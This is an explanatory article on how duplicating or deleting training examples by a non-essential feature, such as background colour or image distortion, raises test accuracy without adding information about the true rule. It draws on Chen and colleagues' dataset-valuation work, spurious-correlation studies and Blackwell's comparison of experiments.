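# Reweighting training data on non-essential features to match a test set

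## Features that do not decide the label, and how training sets are scored

Reweighting training data on a non-essential feature means copying some examples and deleting others according to a property that has no bearing on the right answer, such as the colour of a background or the brightness of a photograph. This continues until the training set has the same mix of that property as the test set. The test score then tends to rise, even though the edited training set contains no example that the original lacked. In some circumstances, reweighting is a legitimate way to correct an unbalanced sample.

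Someone wants a program that looks at an image of a handwritten digit and reports whether it is a 0 or a 1. Every image has either a blue or a green background. Such a program is a *classifier*, which takes an input (the image) and returns a *label* (0 or 1). A training algorithm works out the classifier's rules from a *training set* of labelled images. The developer then checks the classifier on a *test set*, a separate collection of labelled images not used in training. The classifier's *test accuracy* is the share of test images it gets right. A *feature* is any property of the input that a classifier could use, such as the shape of the stroke, its thickness, or the colour behind it.

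### Essential and non-essential features

An *essential feature* is a property of the input that bears on the label. For the digits, that is the shape. A *non-essential feature* tells nothing more about the label once the essential features are known, and background colour is the obvious candidate. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, the source of the main experiments on this kind of reweighting, write the condition as an equation:

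p(y | θ, z, z_N) = p(y | θ, z)

The label is y, the essential features are z, and the non-essential feature is z_N. The parameters of the true model, the rule that connects inputs to labels and that training tries to recover, are written θ (theta). The probability of a label given everything to the right of the bar is p(y | …). According to the equation, once an observer knows the rule and the shape, learning the colour as well does not change the probability of either label, 0 or 1.

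Chen and colleagues also present the assumption as a graphical model, a diagram of which quantities determine which others. In it, θ and z together determine y. The observed input contains both z and z_N, but z_N does not affect y. A classifier for the digits receives only the observed input, a grid of coloured pixels that mixes shape and background.

Whether a feature is essential depends on the task. Colour, which doesn't matter for reading digits, would be almost all that matters for sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. In Chen and colleagues' other image tests, the non-essential features are a brightness or contrast distortion applied to photographs of airplanes and cars, and the artistic style of pictures of cats and dogs.

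The equality is conditional on θ, so it holds for someone who already has the true rule. A classifier trained on a few hundred images has not learned that rule, and colour can still help it predict the label. This is why editing the training set by colour can change the classifier's accuracy.

The condition is also stricter than it looks when the shape is ambiguous. Suppose a smudge could be either a 0 or a 1. By Bayes' rule, colour leaves the odds unchanged only if, among smudges of that shape, the same fraction of 0s as of 1s is on blue. If most of those 0s were on blue but most of the 1s were not, colour would help even an ideal observer, so it would no longer be non-essential. This rarely happens with clean images of 0 and 1, because the shape settles the label.

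### Irrelevant given the shape, and still correlated with the label

A non-essential feature can still be related to the label. In a particular dataset, colour can correlate with the label even if it adds nothing for an observer who sees the shape. Two invented collections of 400 images each illustrate this.

| Group | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 on blue | 150 | 50 |
| 0 on green | 50 | 150 |
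| 1 on blue | 50 | 150 |
| 1 on green | 150 | 50 |

Each row is a *group*, meaning all the examples that share one label and one value of the non-essential feature. The *group mix* is the share of the dataset that each group makes up. In collection A, for example, 0s on blue make up 37.5 percent and 0s on green 12.5 percent. Both collections hold 200 zeros and 200 ones, and 200 blue images and 200 green ones. They differ in how often each label appears with each colour.

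In collection A, three out of four blue images show a 0. A rule that ignores the digit and predicts "0" on blue and "1" on green is correct for 75 percent of A and 25 percent of B. A rule based on shape is correct for every image in both, since a round stroke is a 0 on either background.

The link between blue and 0 in collection A is a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link between a non-essential feature and the label that holds in one dataset but can vanish or reverse in another. It results from the group mix. If every group had 100 images, the correlation would disappear, and colour would still be non-essential.

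Researchers use the word "spurious" loosely, which makes the literature harder to read. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, because it arose by coincidence or because a third variable affects both sides. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated, but changing the tide would not change the brightness. The correlation is spurious by this definition, yet it is stable and would be useful for predicting tides. When Bell and Wang reviewed a first batch of 65 machine-learning papers, they found very few that relied on causal definitions. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a human would not have used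 it, or using it could do harm. The sense that matters for reweighting combines irrelevance to the task with failure on new data.

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), has a similar usage. It describes correlations between "non-essential features" and labels, and defines a group, as above, by a label and an attribute. Its formal definition describes the spurious attribute as non-predictive of the label, but shortly afterwards the survey describes a model that uses the attribute to predict the label. These descriptions are consistent under the conditional definition of Chen and colleagues, because the attribute adds no predictive information once the essential features are known, but may predict the label fairly well for a model that hasn't learned those features.

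The same problem occurs with images other than coloured digits. Photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier trained on them can mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Bell and Wang retell a more troubling case from medicine, reported by Zech and colleagues in 2018. A system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals had learned to use the metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals place it slightly differently, so its position helped identify the hospital, and therefore how common pneumonia was among its patients.

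Such links get into datasets through the way people collect them. Ye and colleagues list selection bias, over-represented groups and sampling noise among the causes. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) emphasises confounders, outside variables that affect both the feature and the label, and attributes the correlation's fragility to them, since the correlation changes when circumstances do. It adds that for a model to tell a spurious feature from a dependable one, the training set must contain cases in which the correlation fails. With the digits, if every 0 were on blue and every 1 on green, the colour rule and the shape rule would fit the training data equally well.

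Standard training does nothing to prevent the colour rule. The algorithm looks for the classifier with the smallest average error over the training set, and that average can be written group by group:

average loss = sum over groups g of (share of g in the training set) × (average loss within g)

The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answers get worse. Each group counts in proportion to its size, and the formula does not distinguish between essential and non-essential features. According to Ye and colleagues, a model will rely on the non-essential feature when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the essential one. A patch of uniform blue, for example, is easier to learn than the outline of a digit. Testing on data in which the correlation is reversed can reveal this reliance. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, does this with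 backgrounds. In the digit example, this means training on A and testing on B.

### Test accuracy as a score for the dataset

Test accuracy is widely used to grade training data as well as classifiers. To choose between two training sets, or to decide whether a filter has improved one, a team trains a model on each version and compares the test accuracies. Everything else stays fixed, so the team attributes any difference to the data. The general task is called dataset valuation. *DU-Shapley* (Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues, 2024) defines it as measuring how much a dataset adds, on top of other datasets, to a chosen measure of success, which is commonly test accuracy.

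Chen and colleagues write the score for an editing method rather than for a single dataset. They call such a method data curation, a term that covers adding, deleting, copying and otherwise reworking examples. If f is the method, then

S_TS(f) = (1/k) × sum over i of Acc(θ̂(f(D_i)), T_i)

To score a method f, one uses k pairs, each consisting of a training set D_i and its test set T_i. For each pair, one applies f to D_i, trains a classifier θ̂ on the result, and measures its accuracy on T_i. The score is the average accuracy over the k pairs. The baseline is the method that changes nothing, f(D) = D, and a method that scores higher looks like an improvement.

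Scoring a training set by how well a model trained on it performs on a test set is simple, requires no theory of what good data is, and measures something people want. But it measures performance on only one test set, and a person buying or building a dataset usually cares about the relation between inputs and labels wherever the model will run. How much performance can differ between the test set and those other settings is partly an empirical question. Chen and colleagues cite Recht and colleagues (2019), who built new test sets by procedures matched to the original ones and found that accuracy could still drop substantially.

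Choosing data by the score raises a more serious concern. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Test accuracy tracks the quality of a dataset reasonably well as long as nobody is adjusting the dataset to raise it. Once someone is, any change that raises accuracy will do, and the easiest may be to make the training data look more like the test data.

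Two people could start with the same flawed set of digits. One throws out the images with wrong labels. The other keeps the wrong labels and throws out images by background colour until the mix of groups matches the test set. If accuracy goes up in both cases, you can't tell from the scores that only the first person corrected anything about what a 0 looks like. The second person doesn't have to cheat in the ordinary sense, by copying test images or knowing their labels, because for the digits it is enough to know the shares of the four groups.

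A higher test score is a real gain if the test set accurately represents the setting where the classifier will be used. Chen and colleagues need not deny this, because their complaint concerns the dataset as evidence about θ. A classifier may do better on a test set with a given group mix even though its training data has become no better a guide to the true rule.

### How the problem came to be posed

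This worry about edited data first arose over data for sale. *Truthful Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, the 2024 version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, concerned marketplaces in which a provider submits a dataset and a buyer scores it. A provider who knows that the score is test accuracy has a reason to doctor the dataset. The abstract lists the likely methods: duplicating data, adding random data, removing data, and reweighting data from different groups. The paper proposed a different score and claimed to guarantee that providers would get their highest expected score by reporting what they had actually observed. It also raised the problem that buyers who rely on accuracy on a small test set may pick a dataset that happens to suit that test set.

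This way of thinking comes from peer prediction, a branch of economics and computer science that studies how to get honest reports from people when nobody can check them against the truth. Shuran Zheng, one of the authors, had already applied it to buying data in a 2020 paper with Yiling Chen and Yiheng Shen.

By 2025 the paper had a new title, *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, and a wider subject. Its abstract no longer mentioned sellers, and instead discussed data curation in general and used Goodhart's law to explain how it goes wrong. The wider subject matters because a well-meaning team that tries a dozen filters and keeps the one with the best benchmark result is under the same pressure as a dishonest seller, and may end up with the same kind of dataset. Chen and colleagues kept the word *strategic* from the marketplace setting, but they apply it to any curation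 method that leaves the dataset no more informative about θ than before, whatever the curator intended. They compare informativeness using a ranking that the statistician David Blackwell introduced around 1950.

The May 2025 version tests both copying and deleting images according to a non-essential feature, using the coloured digits and the distorted photographs of airplanes and cars. The later version, current in September 2026, tests only deletion. It adds the stylised cats and dogs, and a test on preference data for reward models, which learn to tell better chatbot answers from worse ones.

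## How duplicating and removing examples changes the mix and raises test accuracy

The edit requires the number of training examples in each of four groups and each group's share of the test set. In the May 2025 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues apply it to Corrupted CIFAR, their collection of distorted photographs. They start with 120 training photographs, 30 in each group. The test set has 160 photographs, with the groups in the ratio 1:3:3:1. A curator can match that ratio by deleting or copying training photographs.

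| Group | Original training set | Test set | After removal | After duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 0, brightness distortion | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Label 0, contrast distortion | 30 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Label 1, brightness distortion | 30 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Label 1, contrast distortion | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 160 | 80 | 240 |

The same method works for any set of groups. If group g has n_g training examples and makes up a share q_g of the test set, then n_g ÷ q_g is the training set size at which those examples would also make up a share q_g of the training data. For the first row this is 30 ÷ 1/8 = 240, and for the second it is 30 ÷ 3/8 = 80. Removal uses the smallest of these sizes, 80, because a larger total would need images that the second group does not have. Duplication uses the largest, 240, because a smaller total would mean removing images. Each group then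 gets its share q_g of the chosen total. If this gives a fraction, the curator rounds it or copies a random part of the group one extra time.

Both operations keep the number of images balanced across labels and across the two distortions. Half of the photographs in both the original training set and the test set have the brightness distortion, so a curator who compared only those shares would find nothing to correct. The sets differ in how the distortions pair with the labels, so the curator has to know the share of test photographs with each combination of label and distortion.

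Duplicating and removing examples also doesn't change the quality of the labels. Chen and colleagues deliberately flip 10 percent of the training labels, so about 12 of the 120 photographs are mislabeled. Removing or duplicating photographs by group affects wrong and right labels at the same rate, so on average 10 percent of the labels are still wrong afterwards.

A bigger mismatch means removing or duplicating more examples. Giving collection A of the coloured digits (150, 50, 50, 150) the mix of collection B (50, 150, 150, 50) by removal would leave only about 133 of the 400 images. Doing it by duplication would take 1,200 rows, with nine copies of every 0 on green and every 1 on blue.

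### Copying an image is the same as weighting it

A training algorithm that minimises a sum of losses counts an image once for every row it occupies. Three identical rows therefore contribute three times the loss of one row:

total loss = sum over distinct images i of w_i × (loss on image i)

The weight w_i is the number of copies of photograph i. In the duplicated set, 60 photographs have weight 1 and 60 have weight 3. Training on the original set with these weights would produce the same classifier. The match is exact for logistic regression, which Chen and colleagues use, because its loss has a single minimum once a penalty on large coefficients is added. Neural networks usually train on small random batches, so copying and weighting agree on average but not at every step.

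Removal and duplication both give the groups weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 in the overall loss. But after removal, the average loss for each of the two smaller groups is calculated from 10 photographs, while duplication uses all 30.

Statisticians measure the cost of unequal weights with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average of the same precision. If the examples are independent and equally noisy, with variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)². An ordinary average of n examples has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

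n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the duplicated photographs, Σw = 60 × 1 + 60 × 3 = 240 and Σw² = 60 × 1 + 60 × 9 = 600, so the effective sample size is n_eff = 240² / 600 = 96. Duplication doubles the file from 120 rows to 240, but its averages are less precise than those of the original 120 photographs. Removal leaves 80 photographs of equal weight, so its effective sample size is 80. Duplication never does worse than removal by this measure, since it can reach the same shares without discarding any examples. In the digit example, the effective sample size is about 171 for duplication and 133 for removal, out of 400.

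Effective sample size describes the precision of an average. A classifier is more complicated, so effective sample size is only a rough guide to how much evidence an edited dataset holds. It is still useful because 240 rows that include duplicates contain fewer than 240 different photographs.

### A side effect on regularisation

Duplication also changes something that has nothing to do with the group mix. Chen and colleagues train with *L2 regularisation*, a penalty on the squared size of the classifier's coefficients that discourages extreme values. In the software they use, the algorithm minimises

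½ × (sum of squared coefficients) + C × (sum of losses over all rows)

A large C means a weak penalty. The losses are summed, not averaged, so adding rows increases the loss term but leaves the penalty term unchanged. Dividing the objective by C and by the number of rows N gives the average loss plus a penalty of strength 1/(2CN). Going from 120 rows to 240 therefore halves the penalty's strength, as doubling C would, and going from 120 to 80 increases it by 50%.

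A change in accuracy after duplication can therefore come from the new mix, the weaker penalty, or both. Rescaling the weights to add up to 120 (0.5 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 3) would keep the new mix without weakening the penalty. The penalty's effect could be measured separately by copying every photograph once, which weakens the penalty but leaves the original mix unchanged.

Chen and colleagues (May 2025) repeated each test at several values of C, which provides an indirect check. On Corrupted CIFAR with the 1:3:3:1 test set, the gain from duplication barely changed as C rose tenfold, so the weaker penalty probably explains little of it. On Colored MNIST, the gain shrank as C rose, so the weaker penalty may explain more of it.

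### Why the score goes up

Before the edit, the brightness distortion is unrelated to the label, since 30 of the 60 training photographs that have it are labelled 0 and 30 are labelled 1. Removing examples changes these counts to 10 and 30, while duplicating examples changes them to 30 and 90. Both methods make the odds three to one in favour of label 1 for the brightness distortion, and three to one in favour of label 0 for the contrast distortion. The test set has the same odds, so a rule based only on the distortion, which predicts 1 for brightness and 0 for contrast, would be right on 120 of the 160 test photographs, or 75 percent.

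Researchers run a similar check for shortcuts in language data by withholding part of the input that the model should need. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small model trained on both sentences reached 89.4 percent accuracy on a standard dataset. The same model trained without the premise still reached 61.6 percent, while guessing among three equally common answers would give 33.3 percent. The hypothesis alone doesn't determine the answer, so the accuracy above chance must come from wording patterns in the dataset.

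A classifier that can detect both the essential and the non-essential feature will combine them. An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose a classifier summarizes what it can detect of a shape as a single number s, the shape score. Within each label, the score is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is +1 for images with label 1 and −1 for images with label 0. The labels are equally common.

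The best rule that uses only the score predicts "1" when s is above zero. It is wrong when noise pushes the score across zero, and its accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1 percent, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Now add a non-essential feature that points to the correct label three times out of four, and suppose that within each label it has no relation to the score. Bayes' rule adds the two pieces of evidence together as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds for label 1 against label 0:

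log-odds = 2s + ln 3, if the feature points to label 1

log-odds = 2s − ln 3, if the feature points to label 0

The term 2s comes from dividing the two normal densities, and ln 3 is the logarithm of the three-to-one odds. The classifier outputs "1" when the total is positive, so the threshold on s moves from zero to −(ln 3)/2 = −0.549 when the feature points to 1, and to 0.549 when it points to 0.

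The classifier's accuracy is Φ(1.549) = 93.9 percent on images where the feature agrees with the true label and Φ(0.451) = 67.4 percent on images where it disagrees, because disagreement leaves less room for error. Accuracy on a whole test set therefore depends on the share of images in each group.

| Test set | Feature agrees with label | Shape alone | Shape and feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the edited training set (1:3:3:1) | 75% | 84.1% | 87.3% |
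| Balanced (1:1:1:1) | 50% | 84.1% | 80.7% |
| Reversed (3:1:1:3) | 25% | 84.1% | 74.0% |

The classifier in the last column recognizes shapes exactly as well as the one in the column beside it. It scores 3.2 points higher on the matched test set, but 3.5 points lower on the balanced one and 10.1 points lower on the reversed one. The two would score the same on a test set where the feature agrees with the label about 63 percent of the time.

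The extra feature can help because the score s represents what an imperfect classifier reads from the image, not the shape itself. The gain is larger when the classifier reads the essential feature poorly. If the two means were +2 and −2, shape alone would give 97.7 percent accuracy, and adding the feature would raise the matched accuracy only to about 98.1 percent. With no shape information, the feature would raise accuracy from 50 to 75 percent. Chen and colleagues chose the smallest datasets that still gave accuracies of roughly 80 to 90 percent, to keep their sampled datasets from overlapping. This choice also leaves many errors for a non-essential feature to correct.

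### Trained classifiers lean on the easy feature

The calculation assumes a classifier that weights each feature according to how well it predicts the label. Real classifiers often give the simple feature more weight than that. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell the digit 1 from the digit 5, with reddish backgrounds for one digit and greenish backgrounds for the other. Of the 32 numbers the network computes just before its answer, 26 tracked colour almost perfectly and only 4 tracked shape. Accuracy was 99.9 percent on images with the usual colours and 59.1 percent when the colours were random.

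Their explanation is that the network represents the simple feature many times, and the last step of the classifier adds up the repetitions. They work this out for a *maximum-margin* classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. If two features are equally informative but the network represents one of them d times, this classifier gives every representation the same coefficient, so the repeated feature has d times the influence of the other.

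A trained classifier can rely on a non-essential feature, such as the background, even when the task is easy without it because the shape is perfectly legible. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers on tasks of this sort and traced the problem to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that a spurious correlation creates in the training data.

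Larger models show a comparable trade-off between groups. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes further training of two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. The experimenters varied the share of training samples that involved a spurious correlation from none to all, and tested the models on kinds of correlation that were not in that training. As the share rose, accuracy rose on samples with spurious correlations and fell on samples without them. Matching proportions does not fully explain the gain, because the models improved on unfamiliar correlations. The loss is the usual one for groups that the new mix gives less weight.

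*SpurAudio* (2026) measured the same order in audio as the worked example shows across its three test sets. The benchmark pairs sounds with background noise and tests classifiers that must learn a category from one or five recordings. Accuracy was highest when the backgrounds of the test recordings followed the pattern of the examples. It was lower when that pattern broke, and lowest when a test recording's background tended to match examples of a different category.

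Chen and colleagues report accuracy only on test sets with the target mix. Their gains therefore correspond to the first row of the table above, and the losses in the other two rows are predictions for their classifiers, not measurements.

### What the smaller sample costs

Matching the mix raises test accuracy only if the gain outweighs the increase in *estimation error*, which is how far a classifier trained on finite data falls short of the best one possible for its training mix. This error grows as the evidence shrinks. In simple settings it is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

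In the worked example, suppose that estimation error lowers accuracy by e points with the original 120 photographs. By that approximation, it would lower accuracy by 1.5e points after removal, which leaves an effective sample of 80, and by 1.25e points after duplication, which leaves 96. Matching the mix adds 3.2 points, so removal would raise the test score as long as e is below about 6.3 points, and duplication as long as e is below about 12.7. The gain could become a loss if the training set is very small, or if the test mix is so lopsided that removal discards most of the images.

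By this reasoning, duplication should raise accuracy more than removal does. In the May 2025 measurements it did so on Colored MNIST, but removal gained more on Corrupted CIFAR. The likely reason is that effective sample size is a poor guide to how logistic regression performs on the photographs. A pre-trained network, ResNet18, turns each photograph into 512 numbers, and Chen and colleagues add one constant. With 513 coefficients and only 120 photographs, the classifier can almost always fit every training label, including the wrong ones. When the penalty is as weak as theirs, the result is close to the maximum-margin classifier. Duplicating photographs does not move a maximum-margin boundary, because the nearest photographs stay where they are, but deleting photographs can. Duplication would then have a weaker effect than removal, which fits the measurements, though Chen and colleagues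 did not test this explanation.

### Whether a higher score carries over to other test sets

Many machine-learning researchers would expect a gain on one test set to bring a gain on others, and they have good evidence for this. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared many models on data like their training data (*in-distribution*) and on data from elsewhere (*out-of-distribution*). Models that did better on the first usually did better on the second, and the relationship was nearly linear. This pattern became known as "accuracy on the line".

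Most of this work compares different models trained on the same data. Reweighting keeps the model and changes the data, so the line may not hold for edited datasets. The conditions under which it fails to hold are still informative because they overlap with those of the reweighting experiments.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that out-of-distribution accuracy can fall as in-distribution accuracy rises when models exactly fit wrong training labels and the data contain features irrelevant to the task. Their first experiment used a version of Colored MNIST in which digits are labelled by whether they are below 5. They flipped some labels at random and gave each digit a colour that depended on its label. Colour and label matched in 35 percent of one part of the training data, 70 percent of the other part, and 10 percent of the out-of-distribution test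 set. They trained networks of many widths, from 16 to 2,048 units per layer, until each made no errors on its training data. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better on the out-of-distribution test set when label noise was low, but did worse when it was high.

A second experiment used satellite images. Sanyal and colleagues tied the type of object in the image to the region of the world in 90 percent of the training data, corrupted labels with probability 0.5, and trained nearly 400 models. The test images came from a later period. Varying the conditions separated the causes:

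| Label noise | Region tied to label | Training data fitted exactly | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| No | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Yes | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker |
| Yes | No | Not specified | Close to zero |

A spurious correlation was not enough on its own to reverse the relationship in these data. It took noise and exact fitting as well.

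If a 0 is mislabelled as a 1, its shape cannot explain the label. To fit that label, a classifier has to use irrelevant features of the image. Each mislabelled example it memorises makes it depend more on them, so its answers change when those features change.

For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues turned this into a bound. Suppose the classifier uses k irrelevant features, with coefficients between τ and M in size. Let the new data shift those features at random with spread σ, and let γ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against the classifier's coefficients. Then an example that the classifier has placed on the positive side, with a score of at most c, crosses to the other side with probability at least

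1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − c/k)² / (2σ²M²)

The bound applies when c is at most kτγ, meaning the example did not start too far from the boundary. Γ grows with k, so a classifier that relies on many irrelevant features is more fragile.

The simulations used examples with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, and some runs flipped 20 percent of the labels. Larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy with or without this noise. With noise, they lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because a larger set with the same noise rate contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise.

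The simulated shift is harsher than most real ones because the experimenters chose its direction from the trained classifier's coefficients. When they varied that direction, the relationship was negative for shifts within about 45 degrees of the worst one and became more positive beyond that. The noise in the satellite experiment was also extreme. Corrupted CIFAR has far less, with 10 percent of its labels wrong, but it does combine label noise with a non-essential feature and a classifier flexible enough to fit every label. Sanyal and colleagues published the work at the AISTATS conference in 2025.

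Factors other than label noise can also break the linear trend. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, compared accuracy across subpopulations, which is closer to the case of the four groups. When the data contained a spurious correlation, the accuracies of different models formed a moon-shaped curve, and a model's accuracy on one group was a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

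Later studies question whether the straight line was strong evidence that spurious correlations are harmless. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions that a change of data must meet to expose reliance on a spurious feature, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed the line, which suggests that these benchmarks do not shift the spurious correlations in a harmful direction. The equivalent in the worked example would be testing a classifier only on new collections in which the feature still agrees with the label three times out of four.

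Average accuracy can also hide a failure on part of a test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each out-of-distribution test set for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 over the whole test set of 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the images. In a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest such subset was only about 6 percent of the test set.

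A search for negative correlations could find them by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one set of models and measured the correlation on another. The correlation stayed negative when the two sets of models had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative one. The features responsible are harder to identify. The chest X-ray subset had more patients with certain pleural conditions, but most of the datasets lack the records needed to check for such differences. Vision-language models tested without training on these datasets did not show the negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against taking this as robustness, because both sets of images may be equally new to such models, or equally familiar from earlier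 training.

A team without labels from the new setting has few reliable ways to detect the problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. The methods failed on subpopulations where an attribute had a strong spurious correlation with the category. When *ODP-Bench* formed subpopulations from single categories, with no such correlation, a selection of the methods ranked accuracies reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

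## Why the reweighted dataset carries no more information

Chen and colleagues derive mathematically, from the way the curator makes the edited dataset, that reweighting by a non-essential feature adds no information about the true rule. Researchers still have to measure whether a gain on one test set carries over to another.

Their setting is Bayesian. The parameters θ are unknown at the start, and a prior distribution gives the probability of each possible rule before anyone sees data. The training set D depends on θ, because the rule determines which labels go with which shapes. The curator then applies a method f to D. In the simplest case the curator has only D, a fixed target ratio such as 1:3:3:1, and perhaps a random number generator to pick which of the blue 0s to delete. Neither the ratio nor the random numbers depend on θ, so

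p(f(D) | D, θ) = p(f(D) | D)

Once D is known, knowing θ does not help predict the edited dataset, f(D). Three quantities related this way form a *Markov chain*, written θ → D → f(D). Any information about θ in the edited dataset must therefore come from D.

Chen and colleagues also use this chain to define strategic curation formally. They allow the curator some additional information A, such as new images or a list of wrong labels, and write the curation method as f(A, D). The method is strategic if θ → D → f(A, D) is a Markov chain.

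### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

In statistics, an *experiment* is any source of evidence about an unknown state of the world. Mathematically, it is a list of probability distributions over what the observer might see, one for each possible state. Here the state is θ and the observation is a dataset.

One way to compare two experiments is by what a decision-maker could achieve with each. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* starts with a fixed list of actions and a loss for each action in each state. A decision rule assigns an action to every possible observation, and its performance is a list of expected losses, one per state. The performances of all decision rules form the set of results that the experiment makes possible. One experiment is at least as good as another if its set contains the other's for every choice of actions and losses. Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman introduced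 this comparison.

David Blackwell's method, which goes back to Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, does not mention decisions. The first experiment ranks above the second if someone could imitate the second by processing the results of the first, perhaps with added noise. For datasets, this means that there is a processing rule κ with

p(d′ | θ) = sum over d of κ(d′ | d) × p(d | θ)

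for every θ and every possible outcome d′ of the second experiment. The rule κ gives the probability of producing d′ from d. It has to be the same for every θ, since the person doing the processing does not know θ.

The two comparisons always agree. Sherman and Stein had shown this for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that removed the restriction. Van Rooyen's *On Experiments* (2025) calls the result the Blackwell-Sherman-Stein theorem and includes a shorter proof. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the Bayesian form, in which every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with the better experiment, whatever their prior and losses.

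The argument about reweighting needs only the easy half of the theorem. Suppose a procedure g turns the edited dataset f(D) into a classifier. Anyone who has D can apply f and then g to get the same classifier, so every result reachable from f(D) is also reachable from D. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if one experiment does at least as well as another in every decision problem, the second must be a processed version of the first.

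To apply the theorem, Chen and colleagues treat the choice of a trained model h from some class of models as the action, and the model's expected loss L(h, θ) as the loss. This gives

min over h₁ of E[L(h₁(D), θ)] ≤ min over h₂ of E[L(h₂(f(D)), θ)]

h₁ and h₂ are training procedures, which take a dataset and return a model. E is an average over θ and over the datasets that θ could produce, so the inequality doesn't rule out a deletion that happens to help in one case.

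The paper treats the Markov chain and the Blackwell order as equivalent, which is slightly too strong. A chain guarantees the ranking but isn't necessary for it. For example, two datasets of 100 and 200 images collected independently from the same source form no chain, because neither came from the other. The larger one still ranks higher, because deleting 100 of its images at random would produce a dataset statistically equivalent to the smaller one. This difference rarely matters for edited datasets.

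Many pairs of datasets can't be ranked by how much information they carry. For example, a collection of 0s and 1s and a collection of 5s and 8s each support decisions that the other doesn't.

### The data processing inequality

A related result expresses the same limit as a number. The *mutual information* I(θ; D) is the average amount by which seeing D reduces uncertainty about θ, and one bit is the amount that settles a fair coin toss. The *data processing inequality* states that if θ → D → f(D) is a Markov chain, then

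I(θ; f(D)) ≤ I(θ; D)

The proof splits the information in the pair (D, f(D)) in two ways:

I(θ; D, f(D)) = I(θ; D) + I(θ; f(D) | D)

I(θ; D, f(D)) = I(θ; f(D)) + I(θ; D | f(D))

The last term in the first line is the information about θ that the edited dataset adds for someone who already has D, and the chain makes it zero. The last term in the second line is the information D would add for someone who has only the edited dataset, which can't be negative. Setting the two lines equal gives the inequality. Its two sides are equal exactly when D would add nothing, meaning the edit lost no information about θ.

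Other measures of information are also consistent with Blackwell's ranking. Goel and DeGroot's *Comparison of Experiments and Information Measures* works out the ranking's implications for Kullback-Leibler and Fisher information, which measure how sharply data distinguish one value of θ from another. But a higher score on an information measure doesn't imply a higher Blackwell ranking, since a dataset with more mutual information can still be worse for a particular decision.

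For example, suppose an unfamiliar symbol means either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and this is the only unknown part of θ. The training set has three images of the symbol, one on green and two on blue, and each label independently has a 90% chance of being correct. Half the test images are green, so a curator edits the training set to be half green too. The learner picks the majority label and guesses if there is a tie.

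| Training set and learner | Correct reading of the symbol | Information in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original three images | 97.2% | 0.86 bits |
| One blue image deleted at random | 90.0% | 0.74 bits |
| Green image copied, learner counts every row | 93.6% | 0.86 bits |
| Green image copied, learner ignores the copy | 97.2% | 0.86 bits |

Deleting examples loses information. Copying examples avoids that loss but does worse in the third row, because the learner treats a copied label as two independent labels. Colour doesn't help this learner, so matching the test set's colour mix only hurts its results here.

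### Choosing copies by colour

If the colour is visible in the training images, the chain needs no special argument. The curator reads the colours from D and calculates the number of copies, so the edit depends on D and a fixed target. The same would be true if the curator selected images by shape, so this version of the argument applies whether or not the feature is essential.

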